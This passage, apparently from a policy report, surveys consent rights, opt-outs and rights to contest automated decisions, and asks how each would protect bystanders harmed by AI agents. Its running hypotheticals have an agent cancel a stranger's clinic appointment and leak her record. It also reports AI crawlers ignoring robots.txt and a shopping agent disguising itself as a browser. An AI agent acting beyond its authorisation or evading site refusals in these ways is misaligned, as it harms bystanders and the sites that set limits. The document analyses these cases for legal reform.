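The settlement money went to Facebook users, however. Clayton Zellmer, who had no account but appeared in friends' photos, lost a separate lawsuit. A lower court thought it unreasonable to expect Facebook to seek consent from strangers. In 2024 a federal appeals court disagreed and held that the Illinois law protects non-users too. But it ruled against Zellmer because the data Facebook computed from non-users' faces could not identify them.

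People did better against Clearview AI, a company they had never dealt with, which copied billions of photos from the web to build a face search engine. The American Civil Liberties Union and other groups sued in Illinois in 2020. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop offering its database to most private companies nationwide and to stop selling access to anyone in Illinois, including the police, for five years. In a separate class action, a judge approved a settlement in 2025 that gave the people whose faces Clearview had collected a 23% stake in the company, worth an estimated $52 million, because it could not afford a large cash payment.

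Clearview had no practical way to reach most of the people in its database, so it could not have obtained written releases from them. A consent requirement works much like a ban for a company that collects data from strangers in bulk. The 2022 settlement protected people who had done nothing to protect themselves, as a harm limit would. But that protection depended on someone noticing what Clearview was doing, and few people had heard of the company before the New York Times wrote about it in January 2020. The settlement also left Clearview free to serve police forces outside Illinois.

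In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held, in a case against the restaurant chain White Castle, that every scan counted as a separate violation. White Castle's staff scanned their fingers to use its computers, and the company estimated that it might owe more than $17 billion. Because the potential damages had become so large, the legislature changed the law in August 2024 so that a company that repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person, by the same method, owes damages only once. The change mainly helps employers who scan the same workers every day, since a company that scans many people once each still faces a separate claim for each person.

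Similar laws would suit some agent actions better than others. Scanning a face is a single, well-defined act that a company repeats on millions of people, so lawyers can combine many small claims into one large case. Sending a patient's record to a stranger is also easy to define. But an agent can harm people in many unrelated ways, and Rosa may be the only person who ever loses a skin clinic appointment in this way. She would have a claim for a fixed sum, but no class of claimants to share the legal costs with.

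### Collective consent

Ana and Ben could have protected each other by both refusing to sell, though Ben's refusal alone would not have protected him. At the platform's final prices, neither would have sold without expecting the other to sell too. Proposals for collective consent are meant to let larger groups make such decisions jointly.

In *From Clicks to Consensus*, Kyi and colleagues propose consent assemblies. Organisers would choose members at random so that the assembly resembled the affected population. The members would hear from parties with different interests, discuss what they heard, and decide on everyone's behalf whether to consent and on what conditions. The paper sketches one assembly to replace cookie notices and another to decide on the use of data for training generative AI. It is speculative design and leaves trials to future research.

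Negotiation would leave more control with each individual. Kyi and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with different privacy preferences bargained with one another and reached agreement in 97.5% of scenarios, taking just over three minutes on average. That could work for friends who appear in the same photo, but it could not have helped Rosa, because nobody could identify her in advance.

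Other writers favour organised refusal, such as a data strike in which many users withhold their data until a company changes its practices. This gives people leverage only if the company needs something from them, and bystanders often have nothing to withhold.

Acemoglu and colleagues suggest a technical remedy that would require no joint decision. A trusted intermediary would collect Ana's data and remove whatever helps predict Ben's trait before passing on the rest, so Ben would keep his privacy without having to do anything. However, the intermediary would need to know how people's data is related. The method also addresses only inference, so it would not stop an agent from opening Rosa's record directly.

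Medicine already offers a model. As Barocas and Nissenbaum point out, a review board must find a study's risks reasonable before researchers may ask anyone to take part. A patient's consent is therefore only the last of several safeguards.

An assembly has an advantage over individual consent because it can decide for bystanders whom nobody can yet name. A panel of patients could rule that no agent may cancel another person's booking, which would protect Rosa before anyone knew she needed it. But the panel could also vote to allow cancellations, and Rosa would then be bound by a decision she might have opposed. Its authority would be more like a legislature's or a regulator's than that of a person agreeing for herself, and somebody would still have to enforce its rules against the companies that run the agents.

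## Opt-outs and refusal signals

An opt-out lets the company behind an agent act without asking everyone for consent, but it protects a person only if she learns of the practice, finds the control that stops it, and uses it. The company must then recognise that her objection applies to the record, phone number or house in question, and comply.

Any of these steps can fail. California requires data brokers, companies that gather and sell information people did not give them directly, to offer a way to request deletion. The Markup's *It’s easier for Californians to escape data brokers following a Markup investigation* (2026) reports that 35 brokers used code that hid these request pages from search engines, so a person who searched for one would probably not have found it. Nine months after reporters discovered this, eight of the 35 still used such code.

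### How much harm an opt-out prevents

A simple formula shows how losses at each step add up:

protected share = reached × used × honoured × separable

*Reached* is the share of affected people who learn of the opt-out in time. *Used* is the share of those people who find and use the control. *Honoured* is the share of their objections that the organisation recognises and obeys. *Separable* is the share of the harm to a person that her own refusal can prevent.

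Suppose, with invented numbers, that a practice would harm 1,000 people equally. Half of them hear of the opt-out, a fifth of those use it, the organisation honours 70% of the objections, and a refusal prevents half of the harm:

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.035, or 3.5%

In this example, 500 of the 1,000 people affected hear of the opt-out, 100 object, and the organisation honours 70 of the objections. Those 70 people still suffer half of the harm, so total harm falls by 3.5%, as much as if 35 people had escaped it completely. Perfect enforcement would raise the reduction only to 5%, and a campaign that reached everyone would raise it to 7%. Even if everyone heard of the opt-out, objected and had their objection honoured, half of the harm would remain.

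The last term is easy to overlook. It reflects how people's data is interrelated, which is one of Solove's three objections to relying on individual rights in *Why Individual Rights Can't Protect Privacy*, on the TeachPrivacy blog. Ben, for instance, could have saved only 19% of his privacy by refusing to sell his data.

The formula treats everyone alike. An opt-out prevents more harm than the formula predicts if the people with the most to lose are the most likely to object, and less if illness or not speaking the language of the notice makes them less likely to object. The formula also applies only to people who would object if asked, and few studies measure how many people would.

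### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

California first let people stop the sale of their data in 2020, but they had to object to each company separately. The advocacy group Consumer Reports asked volunteers to try this with 214 data brokers. For 42.5% of the brokers, at least one of three testers could not find the opt-out link.

A universal opt-out lets a person object to many companies at once. Do Not Track, which browser makers began adding around 2011, sent a short message with every page request asking the site not to track the visitor. In a 2018 survey by the search company DuckDuckGo, about 23% of American adults said they had switched it on. But no law required sites to obey the signal, and most ignored it. Advertisers and privacy groups could not agree on what counted as tracking, and when Microsoft switched the signal on by default in 2012, advertisers argued that it no longer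 expressed anyone's choice. The standards group responsible for it closed in 2019, and Apple removed the setting from its browser that year because trackers could use the signal itself to tell users apart.

Global Privacy Control, launched in 2020, sends a similar message, but California and several other states require companies to honour it. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which California's attorney general accused it of ignoring the signal, among other things. Compliance is still patchy. When researchers at Wesleyan University crawled more than 11,000 websites in late 2023 and early 2024, fewer than half of the sites they could assess recorded the opt-out in all of their own privacy settings. In a smaller test in 2025, Consumer Reports found that 12 of 40 online retailers appeared to ignore the signal.

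The signal's promoters have claimed more than 50 million users, but some browsers send it by default, so that figure is not a count of people who chose to use it. A Californian law requires every browser to offer the setting from 1 January 2027. This should make the setting easier to find, but it won't stop sites from ignoring the signal.

### The Do Not Call registry

The most successful universal opt-out is probably the US Do Not Call registry. Since 2003, people have been able to add their phone numbers to a single federal list, which telemarketers must check before calling. In a January 2004 Harris poll, 57% of adults said they had signed up, and 92% of those reported fewer calls. By 2024, the list held more than 250 million numbers.

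Opt-outs suit sales calls unusually well. People know about the calls because their phones keep ringing. Callers need the phone number anyway, so they can easily check whether it is on the opt-out list. A household that opts out also avoids nearly all of the harm, since calls to other households do it little damage.

The National Do Not Call Registry's weak point was compliance, because cheap internet calling and faked caller numbers let fraudsters ignore it at little risk. Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which runs the registry, fell from about 5 million in 2021 to about 2 million in 2024, after phone companies had begun to attach digital signatures used to verify a caller's number. Lawsuits and call blocking may also explain part of the fall. The registry has never covered calls from political campaigns or charities, which the law permits.

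### California's deletion platform

Data brokers are much harder to refuse than telemarketers because their work is invisible. CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) observes that people have no direct relationship with brokers and do not necessarily know who they are. In January 2026, CalPrivacy, California's privacy agency, opened the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which sends one request to all registered brokers, of which there are more than 650. Separate requests would take 108 hours at ten minutes each, while a DROP request takes less than ten minutes.

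CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) explains how brokers recognise a person without seeing her details. She enters identifiers such as her email address and phone number, and the platform turns them into a scrambled code by hashing. Since 1 August 2026, each broker has had to download the codes, hash its own records in the same way, and look for matches. If it finds one, it must delete her data and any more it later collects. If the identifiers match several people, the broker may keep the data but not sell it. It may also keep exempt data, such as public records and anything she gave it directly.

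A report of "record not found" may mean that the broker has no data on a person, or that it knows her only by an email address she stopped using years ago. People can improve their chances of a match by entering more identifiers, including a vehicle identification number, but they then have to submit more personal data to get better protection from data collectors.

Sign-ups have grown quickly. CalPrivacy's *Privacy Momentum Builds* (2026) reported more than 300,000 by June, and its *DROP FAQ* (2026) reported over 550,000 by early October. By then, brokers had reported at least one deletion for 99% of users, and 70% of users had reports from 100 or more brokers. Smalley's *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure* (2026) reported more than 600,000 users in late November, with an average of over 200 deletions each. Those users are still only about 2% of California's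 adults.

The compliance figures need careful reading because brokers report their own handling of each request, as Tobin (2026) notes in *The Fine Print*, a column on a privacy app's blog. Tobin adds that a broker can truthfully report a deletion while keeping exempt data and backup copies. Independent audits do not begin until 2028. Many brokers never held the person's data, so 200 deletions among 650 brokers do not mean that the other 450 disobeyed. A broker that fails to process requests faces a fine of $200 per request per day, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP for data brokers*. At that rate, a broker that ignored 600,000 requests would face fines of $120 million a day.

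The platform cannot reach a broker that stays off the register. CalPrivacy has found false information in registrations, and Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers* reports that a Virginia company agreed to pay $36,400 over a late registration. Each person has to opt out individually, but the request works only because an institution keeps the list of brokers and punishes those that ignore it.

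### Opt-outs for bystanders

In 2010 Google prepared to publish photographs of 20 German cities on Street View, its service for looking at streets online. After a public outcry, it let residents apply before the launch to have their homes blurred. The dispute was in the national news for weeks, so many more people heard of this opt-out than of most others. Yet 244,237 households applied, or 2.89% of those in the 20 cities.

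That low figure does not prove that the opt-out failed, because many residents may not have minded the pictures. An opt-out suits a practice that people disagree about, since it lets the minority leave without taking the service away from everyone else. It makes less sense where almost everyone would object. Almost no patients want a stranger's agent to cancel their appointments, so making each of them register an objection would create work and leave anyone who never heard of the register unprotected.

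The German case also shows that one person's refusal can bind others. If a single tenant objected, Google blurred the whole building, including the flats of neighbours who wanted to be visible. The objections did not carry over to the new photographs Google published in 2023, so people who wanted their house blurred had to apply again.

Website owners have a similar tool against crawlers, programs that copy pages automatically. A file called robots.txt, in use since 1994, lists which crawlers may visit which parts of a site. It was designed for search engines, but many owners now use it to refuse companies that collect text and images for AI. The file is only a request, and a crawler can ignore it and copy the pages anyway.

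In 2025 a team at Duke University published an experiment in which it changed the robots.txt instructions on the university's websites and tracked how 130 self-declared bots responded over 40 days. The bots were less likely to comply with stricter instructions, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked robots.txt at all. TollBit, which sells publishers tools for charging AI crawlers, reported that the share of AI bot requests ignoring robots.txt rose from 3.3% in late 2024 to 13.3% in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit has a commercial interest in the problem, but its figures fit the Duke results.

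A survey of more than 200 professional artists found that many wanted to block AI crawlers but did not know how, or used a hosting service that did not allow them to edit their site's robots.txt file.

Google and the AI company Perplexity both state in their technical documentation that programs which fetch a page at a user's request generally ignore robots.txt. They reason that such a program stands in for the user's browser, and nobody expects a browser to check the file. But an agent can visit thousands of pages for one user and act on what it finds, so a site owner may have good reason to treat it differently from a human visitor. The file also protects only the site's owner. Shambaugh could not have used it to stop an agent from reading about him on other people's pages.

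### Automated decisions in California

California has also created an opt-out from automated decisions. Smalley calls the state's rules on automated decision-making technology the most comprehensive in the country. They are part of a wider package, also covering audits and risk assessments, that took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies that already use the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on automated decisions.

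The rules apply when software replaces, or substantially replaces, a human in a significant decision about a person, meaning one that provides or denies financial services, housing, education, work or healthcare. Before using the software, the company must tell the person what it will do and how to refuse. If she opts out after processing has begun, the company must stop using the software for her within 15 business days.

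A company does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who has the power to change the result. It can also avoid the rules altogether by keeping a human in the process who understands the software's output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to decide otherwise. Some employers and schools also have an exception for hiring and admissions if their software works as intended and does not discriminate.

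The rules would help the loan applicant whose bank uses an agent to assess her, because the bank knows who she is and can notify her. They suit Rosa badly because, although she could argue that cancelling a clinic appointment denies her healthcare, the deployer could not have notified her before it knew she would be affected.

### Calls with an artificial voice

US law already goes further than an opt-out for one kind of agent action, phone calls in an artificial voice. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 forbids using "an artificial or prerecorded voice" in most calls to mobile phones and homes unless the person called has agreed beforehand. For sales calls, Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulations require that agreement in writing. A person who receives an unlawful call can sue for $500, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly.

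In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The next month, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. An agent that phones people therefore needs their consent first, even if it can hold a conversation. Since a 2025 Supreme Court decision, however, federal trial courts no longer have to follow the FCC's reading of the statute, so some could decide differently.

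Telephone law has an advantage that most agent law would lack, because a call has an obvious recipient whom the caller can identify in advance. But the restriction does not generally cover the business landlines on which many restaurants take bookings, so an employee who answers an agent's call there has no right to be asked for consent beforehand. Federal law also has no general rule requiring AI callers to identify themselves as AI. A bill to require disclosure in AI robocalls was still before Congress in August 2026, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026).

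### What agent identifiers would add

An agent on the web can look exactly like a person using a browser. A site that wants to refuse agents, or only the agents of one company, must first recognise them. An agent identifier is a credential sent with an agent's requests that shows who runs the agent.

One method, Web Bot Auth, uses digital signatures. The company that operates the agent keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the site uses the public key to check the signature. Another company cannot forge the signature, so it cannot pass off its own program as the agent just by putting a false name in the label that browsers send. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests this way in 2025.

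With identifiers, the clinic could have set its booking system to let agents read free slots but not cancel anything. If an agent misbehaved, the clinic would also have known which company to contact. In the formula, identifiers mainly raise *honoured*, because a site can enforce a refusal itself if it can tell whom it is refusing. Amazon raised this issue when it sued Perplexity in November 2025, complaining that Perplexity's shopping agent entered Amazon's site disguised as an ordinary browser.

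A signature identifies the operator only if the operator chooses to sign. The person behind MJ Rathbun, who ran the agent on a private computer, could have left the signature out. Sites could refuse all unsigned traffic, but that would also shut out people whose browsers do not sign anything. Even when traffic is signed, the signature usually identifies a company rather than the user who set the task, so a bystander would still need the company's cooperation to identify that user.

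Identifiers also give a site information about the agent but give the agent none about the people its actions will affect. Rosa would need a list of objections that agents had to consult, much as telemarketers consult the Do Not Call registry. DROP's hashing method could let an agent check a name against such a list without revealing everyone on it. That could work for actions on a named record, such as cancelling a booking, if the agent recognised that the record belonged to someone else. It could not help people an agent harms indirectly, for example by putting bad code into a library they use. No individual refusal can keep that code out of the library, so *separable* is close to zero.

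### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a bill in Congress, would put agent identification into federal law. The office of Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, released a discussion draft in June 2026, and Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. The U.S. Senate's entry for the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) named no other sponsor. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and has not become law.

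The bill is mainly about competition. It would give users of large online platforms the right to choose an agent from any registered provider and have it shop, post or change settings for them. The June draft calls such an agent a "custodial user agent". It would have to follow the user's directions, avoid foreseeable harm to the user, protect the data it handles and record what it does. It could not pass its authority to another agent without the user's specific permission.

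Neither a contract nor a user's consent could waive these duties. The bill would therefore let users choose their agent freely while limiting the harm any agent may do to them. The FTC could remove a provider from the register for violations and seek fines, counting each affected user as a separate violation.

The draft AI AGENT Act would give websites some information about agents but take away some of their freedom to refuse them. Senator Warner's office's one-page summary, *AI AGENT Act*, states that agents will make clear to third-party websites that they have valid authorisation. The draft would implement this through FTC rules on verifying requests and technical standards for checking an agent's identity, its registration and whether the user has withdrawn permission. A platform with more than 50 million American customers would have to give agents access on fair terms and could no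 longer refuse them all.

Such a platform could still exclude an agent if its provider had not registered, if it repeatedly helped with fraud, or if the user had revoked consent. It could also refuse agents that did not meet its security standards, but it would have to report each refusal to the FTC and give the provider time to fix the problem (14 days in the draft). According to the *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from Senator Warner's office, platforms could charge for or limit excessive traffic, such as that from an agent that checks a price thousands of times an hour.

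Smaller sites like the clinic's would have no duty to admit agents. They might benefit if the identity standards became common, but the draft would not require an agent to identify itself to them. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes another gap in the introduced bill, which does not address agents that operate a user's browser and appear to the site as the user. Those agents are the hardest for a site to recognise.

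Senator Warner's draft relies on trustworthy records of what an agent did and why, and on a dependable way for users to withdraw its authority. Goodman (2026) argues in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* that neither yet exists to the standard required. She thinks the draft could still work, because a legal deadline can push companies to develop these tools if the government can enforce it. But she warns that the FTC has become less independent of the president.

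The bill would give bystanders little protection. Its duty to avoid foreseeable harm protects only the user. An agent must also act as carefully as a prudent person would, and a court might apply that duty to other people, but the draft does not say so. The bill would also set up a working group on harm from agents' fraud, misuse or mistakes, but its task covers businesses and the government, not private individuals. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the bill does not settle who pays when an agent acts without authority.

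One clause would help Rosa, perhaps unintentionally. The draft defines user data as information that can be linked to "a specific person", who need not be the agent's user. An agent that obtains such data on a user's behalf must safeguard it and may share it only as far as the task requires. Sending Rosa's record to Daniel would arguably break that rule. However, the clinic's site is not a large platform, and it is unclear whether an agent's duties would apply there.

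Rosa would also have trouble enforcing the rule. The draft provides a complaints procedure for users, large platforms and agents, but not for other people. The agent must show its records to Daniel if he asks, but has no duty to show them to her. Daniel can also tell the agent to delete them, which could destroy the best evidence of what happened to her appointment.

The bill would not let her refuse agents in advance, since it creates no register of people who object. It would leave telephone law unchanged, so an agent would still have to ask her before calling her mobile phone, but it would not have to ask before cancelling her appointment.

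## Challenging what an agent or algorithm did

A person who had no chance to refuse an agent may still be able to challenge what it did. For bystanders, this has an advantage over consent rights and opt-outs, because nobody has to predict whom the agent will affect. Rosa can complain after she loses her appointment, when it is already clear who was affected.

### The parts of a challenge

A complete right to contest has five parts:

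- Notice: the person learns that an automated system acted and that the action affected her.
- Reasons: she gets an explanation specific enough to show what went wrong.
- Human review: someone with the authority to change the outcome looks at the case again.
- Correction: the organisation fixes the record or reverses the decision.
- Repair: it makes up for harm that correction cannot undo.

In the clinic case, correction could restore Rosa's booking if she called in time, but the leaked record would need repair. The deployer might delete its copies, ask Daniel to delete his, and pay Rosa compensation.

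Laws often grant only some of these parts. A person may learn why she lost but be unable to do anything about it because she can't get a review, or she may get a review but have to argue against a decision she doesn't understand because she was given no reasons.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The best-known right of this kind, in Article 22 of the GDPR, is the right not to be subject to a decision made entirely by a machine if the decision has legal effects or affects the person about as seriously. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on their explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Under Article 15, the person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

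The EU's Court of Justice has read these provisions broadly. In December 2023 it ruled on SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, which had given a bank a poor score for a loan applicant. SCHUFA refused to explain the score in detail and argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had no way to get an explanation, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have had to. The court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle. A company can therefore violate it even if nobody objects, and to that extent it protects people who do nothing, as a harm limit does.

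An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025, a court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might help. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much she may see.

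Companies can try to escape Article 22 by adding a person to the process. Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud, and argued that its staff had reviewed the cases. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that this human involvement was little more than symbolic, and ordered Uber to explain the decisions. The drivers had built their case on requests for their own data. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) cites Uber drivers as an example of workers who used such requests to defend their rights.

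### Individual rights in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds two rights, which differ greatly in who can use them. Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act can complain to the national market surveillance authority, even if they were not affected. The authority must take the complaint into account but does not have to resolve the complainant's own problem.

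Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a significant decision about them is based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, such as those used for credit scoring or hiring. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even if a human made the final decision, so it covers cases that Article 22 misses. However, it does not include a right to have the decision reviewed.

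Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk AI system. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for these systems to 2 December 2027, and Digital Policy Alert records that the political deal behind the amendment also set a fixed starting date for Article 26(11). The right to an explanation is unlikely to help many people before December 2027, because it applies only to high-risk systems.

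### What legislators are changing

Another EU package, the Digital Omnibus on data rules, would amend the GDPR, but it is still pending, so Article 22 remains unchanged. Member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reported that the European Parliament expected to settle its position in February. *Ranking*, by the privacy campaign group noyb, analysed more than 1,000 proposed amendments before Parliament on the GDPR and the cookie rules.

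The European Commission originally proposed to rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states seem to have agreed, since a June 2026 draft of their position, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), appears to restore the "right not to be subject" to such decisions.

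But the June draft keeps a less visible change to the contract exception. A company could rely on that exception even if a human could have made the decision. A bank that once had staff assess loans could therefore argue more easily that automated assessment is necessary for its contracts. Customers would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the result, but they would probably need those rights more often.

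The Commission also wanted to let companies refuse data requests from people who "abuse" the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. Such a rule could have affected the Uber drivers, who wanted their data for an employment dispute. The June draft instead focuses on whether the person intended abuse, for instance by provoking a refusal in order to demand compensation. Turki reports that, according to a European Trade Union Institute study, the package would still weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU.

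The United Kingdom has already gone further, replacing its version of Article 22 in February 2026 under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Companies may now make significant automated decisions on most of the legal grounds for processing data, but stricter rules still apply to sensitive data such as health records. In return, companies must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Much of the protection now depends on the affected person using these rights.

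Colorado made a similar trade when it repealed and replaced its 2024 AI Act before the act took effect. The act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. It is due to apply from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

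Colorado's new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions, so a company cannot avoid it by having an employee approve the result. According to the summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the company must describe the tool's role in plain language within 30 days of an adverse decision. The person may correct wrong data and request meaningful human review. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that, unlike California's rules, the law gives no right to opt out. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, adds that many industries are exempt and that only the attorney general can enforce the law, so a person cannot sue a company that ignores their request for review.

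### How often people challenge decisions, and how often they succeed

The share of people who challenge a decision and the share of challenges that succeed measure different things. A high success rate is weak evidence about the decisions nobody challenged, because people with strong cases are more likely to challenge them.

The earliest European evidence concerns lawsuits. In the early and late 1990s, Mayer-Schönberger asked Germany's state data protection commissioners about people who had sued for damages over their data rights (*Beyond Privacy, Beyond Rights*, 2010). He found no such case in a country of more than 80 million people, and none in Austria, although people there had had a constitutional right to data protection for more than three decades. Germany had meanwhile made it easier to sue by introducing no-fault compensation for illegal processing by the government and shifting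 the burden of proof in cases against companies, but the literature reported no significant increase in enforcement.

Mayer-Schönberger argues against the explanation that people did not mind, citing a European survey in which about 64% were concerned about their privacy online. Another possible explanation is that a few famous cases were enough to make companies behave. But the most famous, about the German census, challenged a statute on constitutional grounds, and the plaintiffs the court heard included a privacy scholar and a politician.

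These findings show only how rarely people sued, not how often they would have won or how many complained without suing. They are also old, and German courts have since received thousands of claims over a leak of Facebook users' data, many of them filed by law firms that handle such claims in bulk.

Better figures exist for credit reports because Americans have been able to dispute errors in them since the 1970s. For a study published in 2012, the Federal Trade Commission had 1,001 people check their reports from the three national agencies with expert help. About 26% found at least one error that could have affected their credit score. Roughly four in five of those who filed a dispute had a report changed, and about 5% of all participants moved into a better risk category, which could have made a loan cheaper. In 2015, the commission followed up with 121 people whose disputes had not been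 fully resolved. Nearly 70% still believed that their report contained an error, and about half of them planned to give up.

Without that help, few people file a dispute. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau estimated in 2012 that fewer than one in five Americans obtained their credit file each year. The agencies received about 8 million disputes in 2011 and held files on more than 200 million people, so at most 4% of those people filed one. The 4% and the 26% are not directly comparable because errors can stay on a file for years, but the gap is large.

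Social media users can appeal much more easily. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, a platform must give reasons when it removes a post and offer a free internal appeal. The European Commission reported in early 2026 that users had challenged about 165 million moderation decisions in this way since 2024, and that platforms had reversed about 30% of them. Platforms record billions of decisions a year in a public database, so users appealed at most a few per cent. Many of the unchallenged decisions probably concerned spam or product listings that nobody wanted to defend.

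Users can also take a dispute to an independent body certified under the Act, usually at little or no cost. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the bodies, reported in 2025 that it had overturned more than three-quarters of the decisions it ruled on, but many of these were default rulings, made because the platform had not supplied the disputed content. Platforms do not have to follow the rulings, so a user who wins may still not get her post back.

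Most people do not appeal, even when their health is at stake. The health policy organisation KFF found that private insurers in the US Medicare Advantage programme refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. Appeals therefore changed about 9.6% of all refusals (0.117 × 0.817), and nobody knows how many of the rest were wrong.

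All these people had an account, a file or an insurance policy with the organisation they were challenging, and most received a notice of the decision. Bystanders often have no such relationship and receive no notice, so they are likely to complain even less often.

### Kaminski and Urban's case for a right to contest AI

In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Kaminski and Urban argue that the United States should adopt a general right to challenge significant AI decisions. American proposals at the time focused on audits, impact assessments and other measures that apply to a whole system. A system that is accurate on average can pass an audit and still be wrong about a particular person, and that person may be the only one who knows the fact it missed. A right to be heard also respects the person's dignity. The US Constitution already requires the government to offer due process before taking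 away someone's liberty or property, and Kaminski and Urban want a version of that principle to cover private companies.

Existing procedures for challenging a decision can be compared by how precisely the law prescribes the steps and by whether it gives the challenger a substantive right that the reviewer must apply. The GDPR is weak on both, because it leaves companies to design the procedure and sets no rule for when a contested decision must change.

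American credit card law is much more definite. It defines what counts as a billing error and gives a cardholder 60 days to dispute a charge in writing. The card company must acknowledge the letter within 30 days and resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, and no later than 90 days. The cardholder does not have to pay the disputed amount in the meantime.

A similar rule could have helped Rosa. The clinic would have to restore her slot as soon as she complained, while it investigated, and could then pass any cost on to the deployer. Like the card company, the clinic already knows its customer and controls the record. But the rule would need a way to deal with Daniel, who may by then have arranged his week around the same appointment.

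In *The Limitations of Privacy Rights* (2023), Solove gives individual challenges a smaller role and argues that the right to correct one's data should be a backstop. To use it, a person has to find the record, notice the error and prove it, then do the same at every other organisation with a copy. An organisation can check its own records more easily, so it should have a duty to keep them accurate. The person also sees only their own result. If a credit model underrates everyone in their neighbourhood, their file may contain no error to correct.

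The disagreement is mostly about emphasis, since Kaminski and Urban want their right in addition to system-wide rules. Low appeal rates support Solove, because if people challenge only a few per cent of decisions, most errors will remain unless someone else looks for them. But the appeals people do make often succeed, which supports Kaminski and Urban, since each success involves a mistake, or at least a doubtful decision, that the organisation's own checks missed. Regulators can also use successful appeals to decide where to look, provided somebody collects them.

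### Decisions about a person and actions that affect a stranger

Most of these rights assume that someone made a decision about the person who objects, but an agent can harm a bystander without assessing her. If Rosa's clinic is in the EU, she could argue that cancelling her appointment was an automated decision under Article 22. In the SCHUFA case, the court interpreted "decision" to cover many kinds of acts, and European regulators' guidance gives access to health services as an example of a significant effect. The deployer would reply that its agent never evaluated Rosa and was only carrying out Daniel's request.

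If Rosa won that argument, the cancellation would be unlawful, but she would not have the right to contest it. That right covers only decisions made under the contract or consent exception, and she had no contract with the deployer and never consented. She would have to complain to the data protection authority or sue, and neither would be quick enough to save a Thursday appointment.

Other laws fit Rosa's case less well. A booking assistant is probably not on the AI Act's list of high-risk systems, so she would have no right to an explanation. She could complain under Article 85, but few of the Act's duties are likely to apply to such an assistant. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology used in a decision or judgment "concerning an individual", and nobody made a decision or judgment about her.

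Her ordinary data rights may be more useful because they do not depend on a decision. When she asks the clinic who received her record, it must name the actual recipients if it can identify them, as the Court of Justice ruled in 2023 in a case against the Austrian postal service. The clinic must also tell her about any data breach likely to put her at high risk. The June draft of the EU amendments would keep that duty, but clinics would no longer have to report less serious breaches to the authority, and would have 96 hours instead of 72 to report the others. Authorities would then learn of fewer small incidents, which might be the first signs of a pattern of misbehaving agents.

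Only individuals have data rights, so organizations such as Hugging Face and Services Australia could not use them. The rights cover only personal data, so they do not address harm from faulty code. A European in Shambaugh's position could ask for false statements to be corrected or removed, subject to exceptions for free expression, but he would first have to identify whom to ask.

A legislature could create broader rights. Under the Digital Services Act, a person who reports someone else's post can appeal if the platform leaves it up, and the post's author can appeal if the platform takes it down. An equivalent rule for agents would let anyone affected by an action demand a review, even if the action wasn't about them.

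### Following an agent's action from permission to complaint

A broad right of this kind would work only if someone could connect the complaint to what the agent did. Shi and DiFranzo divide an agent's action into seven stages and ask whether an outsider could follow it through all of them. The table applies these stages to the clinic case and shows how many of the 63 public documents in their audit clearly described each stage, or the function closest to it.

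| Stage | What Rosa would need to establish | Clearly described in |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Whether Daniel's request allowed the agent to touch other people's bookings | 17 |
| Action | Which command cancelled her appointment | 40 |
| Trace | What record links Daniel's request to that command | 37 |
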